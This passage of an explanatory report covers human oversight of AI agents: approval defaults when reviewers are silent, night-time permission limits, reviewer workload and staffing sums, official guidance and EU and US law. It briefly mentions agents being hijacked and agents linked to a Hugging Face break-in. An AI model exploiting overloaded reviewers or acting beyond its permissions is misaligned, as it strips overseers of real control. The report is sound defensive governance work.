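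| Handles customer records | Corrections, if the old version survives | Records read per hour | Sending records out, permanent deletion |

### When nobody answers

An approval rule must also specify what happens if the reviewer doesn't reply. The safest general rule is to treat silence as refusal and block the action until someone approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar default, in which an uncertain agent stops and refers the matter to a person.

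Under this rule, an overwhelmed reviewer who stops answering lets nothing through. The rule gives no protection against a tired reviewer who approves everything.

Requests that wait for human approval pile up. An agent that makes two requests an hour over a 64-hour weekend leaves 128 for Monday morning. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes more than four hours, and the reviewer will be tempted to approve them in bulk.

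Letting old approval requests expire would help, because the situation may change before someone approves them. If an agent asks on Friday to refund a customer, a colleague may have paid the refund by Monday, and a late approval could pay it twice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking the agent's authority each time it takes a privileged action, especially after a delay. An agent that has to ask again can also drop requests that no longer matter.

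Refusal is sometimes the more harmful default when nobody replies to an agent's request. Suppose an online shop's security certificate expires on Sunday and the agent asks to renew it. If the default is refusal, customers can't use the shop until Monday, while an unnecessary renewal would do almost no harm. The company should list such exceptions in advance and choose the default whose mistakes would be easier to fix.

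### Fewer permissions when nobody is on duty

Brazil applies this idea to payments. In October 2021, to deter robbers who forced people to transfer money through Pix, the country's instant payment system, its central bank introduced a default limit of 1,000 reais on nighttime transfers between individuals. Customers could ask for a higher limit, but their bank had to wait at least 24 hours before granting it, so a robber couldn't make a victim raise it on the spot.

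A company could likewise give an agent a lower spending cap at night and block irreversible actions until morning. It would be better to base these permissions on whether someone is on duty than on the time. Citigroup's mistaken order was placed on a bank holiday, which a weekday schedule would have treated as fully staffed. If the agent gets its daytime permissions only after someone confirms they are on duty, it keeps the stricter ones when that person is unexpectedly absent.

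The system also has to recheck permissions while the agent works. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up. Such a system could let an agent that began a job at 5 p.m. keep its daytime permissions all night. The Directorate recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions, which would expire even if someone forgot to withdraw them.

This rule moves risky work into office hours, when reviewers are already busy. Suppose an agent makes five risky requests an hour around the clock, and one reviewer can handle 30 an hour. If the week's requests are squeezed into 40 office hours, the reviewer gets 21 an hour, and the average request takes about seven minutes to clear, including the wait. If the agent makes seven requests an hour instead, the reviewer gets 29.4 an hour and the average rises to 100 minutes, which is too slow for many purposes.

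### No more agents than reviewers can follow

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. Companies should track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the company has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends limiting how many sub-agents can run at once, since an agent that starts others could otherwise use up the reviewers' time by itself.

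Suppose a reviewer can handle 24 requests an hour without long delays, and each agent makes three an hour. One reviewer can then oversee eight agents, so a company with 100 agents needs 13 reviewers on duty at a time. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about 55 people working 40 hours each. Many companies would decide that the agents weren't worth that much staff.

If the company redesigned the work so that each agent made one request every two hours, a reviewer could follow 48 agents, and 13 people could cover the week. The company would do this by removing unnecessary requests, mostly those about actions that people can undo. Raising each reviewer's quota could also reduce staffing, but it makes each review worse.

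Even 24 an hour may be too many for a whole shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people. They also recommend dropping productivity targets that reward reviewers for approving quickly. These measures reduce the number of agents a team can follow, so the company should include them in its staffing estimate from the start.

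### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It is the most cautious of the recent official documents and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would probably rule out two of the three agents above, those that make payments and handle customer records. The guidance also recommends expanding an agent's access in phases and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency.

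An expert report from a meeting in Singapore the same month gives agents more room to earn autonomy. It proposes matching approval requirements to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable. It also describes a graduated response developed at IBM, which first slows the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases.

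Letting an agent earn autonomy makes sense when the concern is ordinary mistakes. If an agent has made 1,000 payments without an error, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%. But you can predict almost nothing from that record about what the agent would do if someone hijacked it. A company could reasonably relax approval for reversible actions when an agent has a good record, and still require it for irreversible ones.

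The Australian multi-agent framework focuses more on the limits of reviewers. It also recommends letting them stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back its actions. A reviewer who can only approve or reject requests cannot deal with an agent that has already gone wrong.

All three documents recommend human control over irreversible or high-impact actions, but none appears to say how many minutes a person should need to intervene. A single figure for all agents would make little sense, though the documents could require each organisation to calculate its own, test it and explain how it uses that figure to limit the agent.

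### What the law requires

In the EU, the main legal duty is in Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must halt "in a safe state", which matters for an agent halfway through a set of linked payments.

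These duties don't apply yet. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. Many agents that edit code or pay suppliers will fall outside the high-risk rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum time for a person to intervene, but it requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could argue that a stop button that takes staff an hour to reach isn't suitable for an agent that can do serious harm in a minute, though a court might not agree.

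The draft European standard on human oversight may make this more precise. Its clauses, as listed by DIN, include "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict". The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were late.

American state laws set exact deadlines, but these are for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

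A developer can meet these deadlines without preventing any harm. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026. Under a 72-hour deadline starting then, a report on 23 July would have been on time, even though Hugging Face had shut the agents out ten days earlier. Reports can still help other companies avoid the same failure, but a company that wants to stop its agents in time has to set itself a much shorter deadline.

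### Is the delay worth the cost?

Limiting an agent can remove much of the benefit a company hoped for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that many agent projects never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't predict. Companies often respond by restricting the agent to narrow, routine tasks, which makes approval easier but rules out many other uses.

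Sorting actions reduces this cost but doesn't remove it. The coding agent can make hundreds of edits without waiting for anyone, and the records agent may never reach its cap in normal use. But if every task in a job ends in an irreversible action worth a few pounds, two minutes of a reviewer's time may cost more than the agent saves. The company then has to accept a capped loss or leave the job to people.

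Delay can also help attackers. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. The average fell below a year around 2021 and below a month in 2025. In 2026 it fell below a week, then below a day. If software can produce a repair within minutes, waiting for a person to approve it may give attackers the time they need.

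This is a strong argument for letting software take defensive actions that people can quickly reverse. Disconnecting one office computer from the network can stop an intruder, and an engineer can reconnect it if the alarm was false. A company can approve such actions in advance and cap how many computers the software can disconnect before it needs human approval. A hospital would exclude the machines its patients depend on.

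Software fixes are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because withdrawing a faulty one may not undo the damage, as with CrowdStrike's 2024 update. A company can release fixes in stages, with shorter stages during an attack. The opinion piece distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions and doesn't argue for removing people everywhere, so its argument is compatible with a time budget.

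Its objection about responsibility is harder to answer. A company can name a reviewer as accountable for a decision that the reviewer had no realistic way to check. The piece cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", which ProPublica described in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, and American escorts entered their changes, often without understanding them. The arrangement met the requirement for an American in the process but provided little real control.

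More training for the escorts might have helped, but no training lets a person check an hour's work in ten seconds. The piece argues that the people who built the system and decided what it could do should then bear more responsibility. For an AI agent, that includes the managers who set its caps and chose how many agents each reviewer must follow. US financial regulation already works partly this way, since a broker's chief executive must certify the firm's trading controls every year.

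If a reviewer can't check an action in the time available, the company should slow the agent down until the reviewer can, or drop the approval step and treat the action as automatic. Dropping the step is defensible if the company has capped the possible loss and a named manager has accepted that loss.
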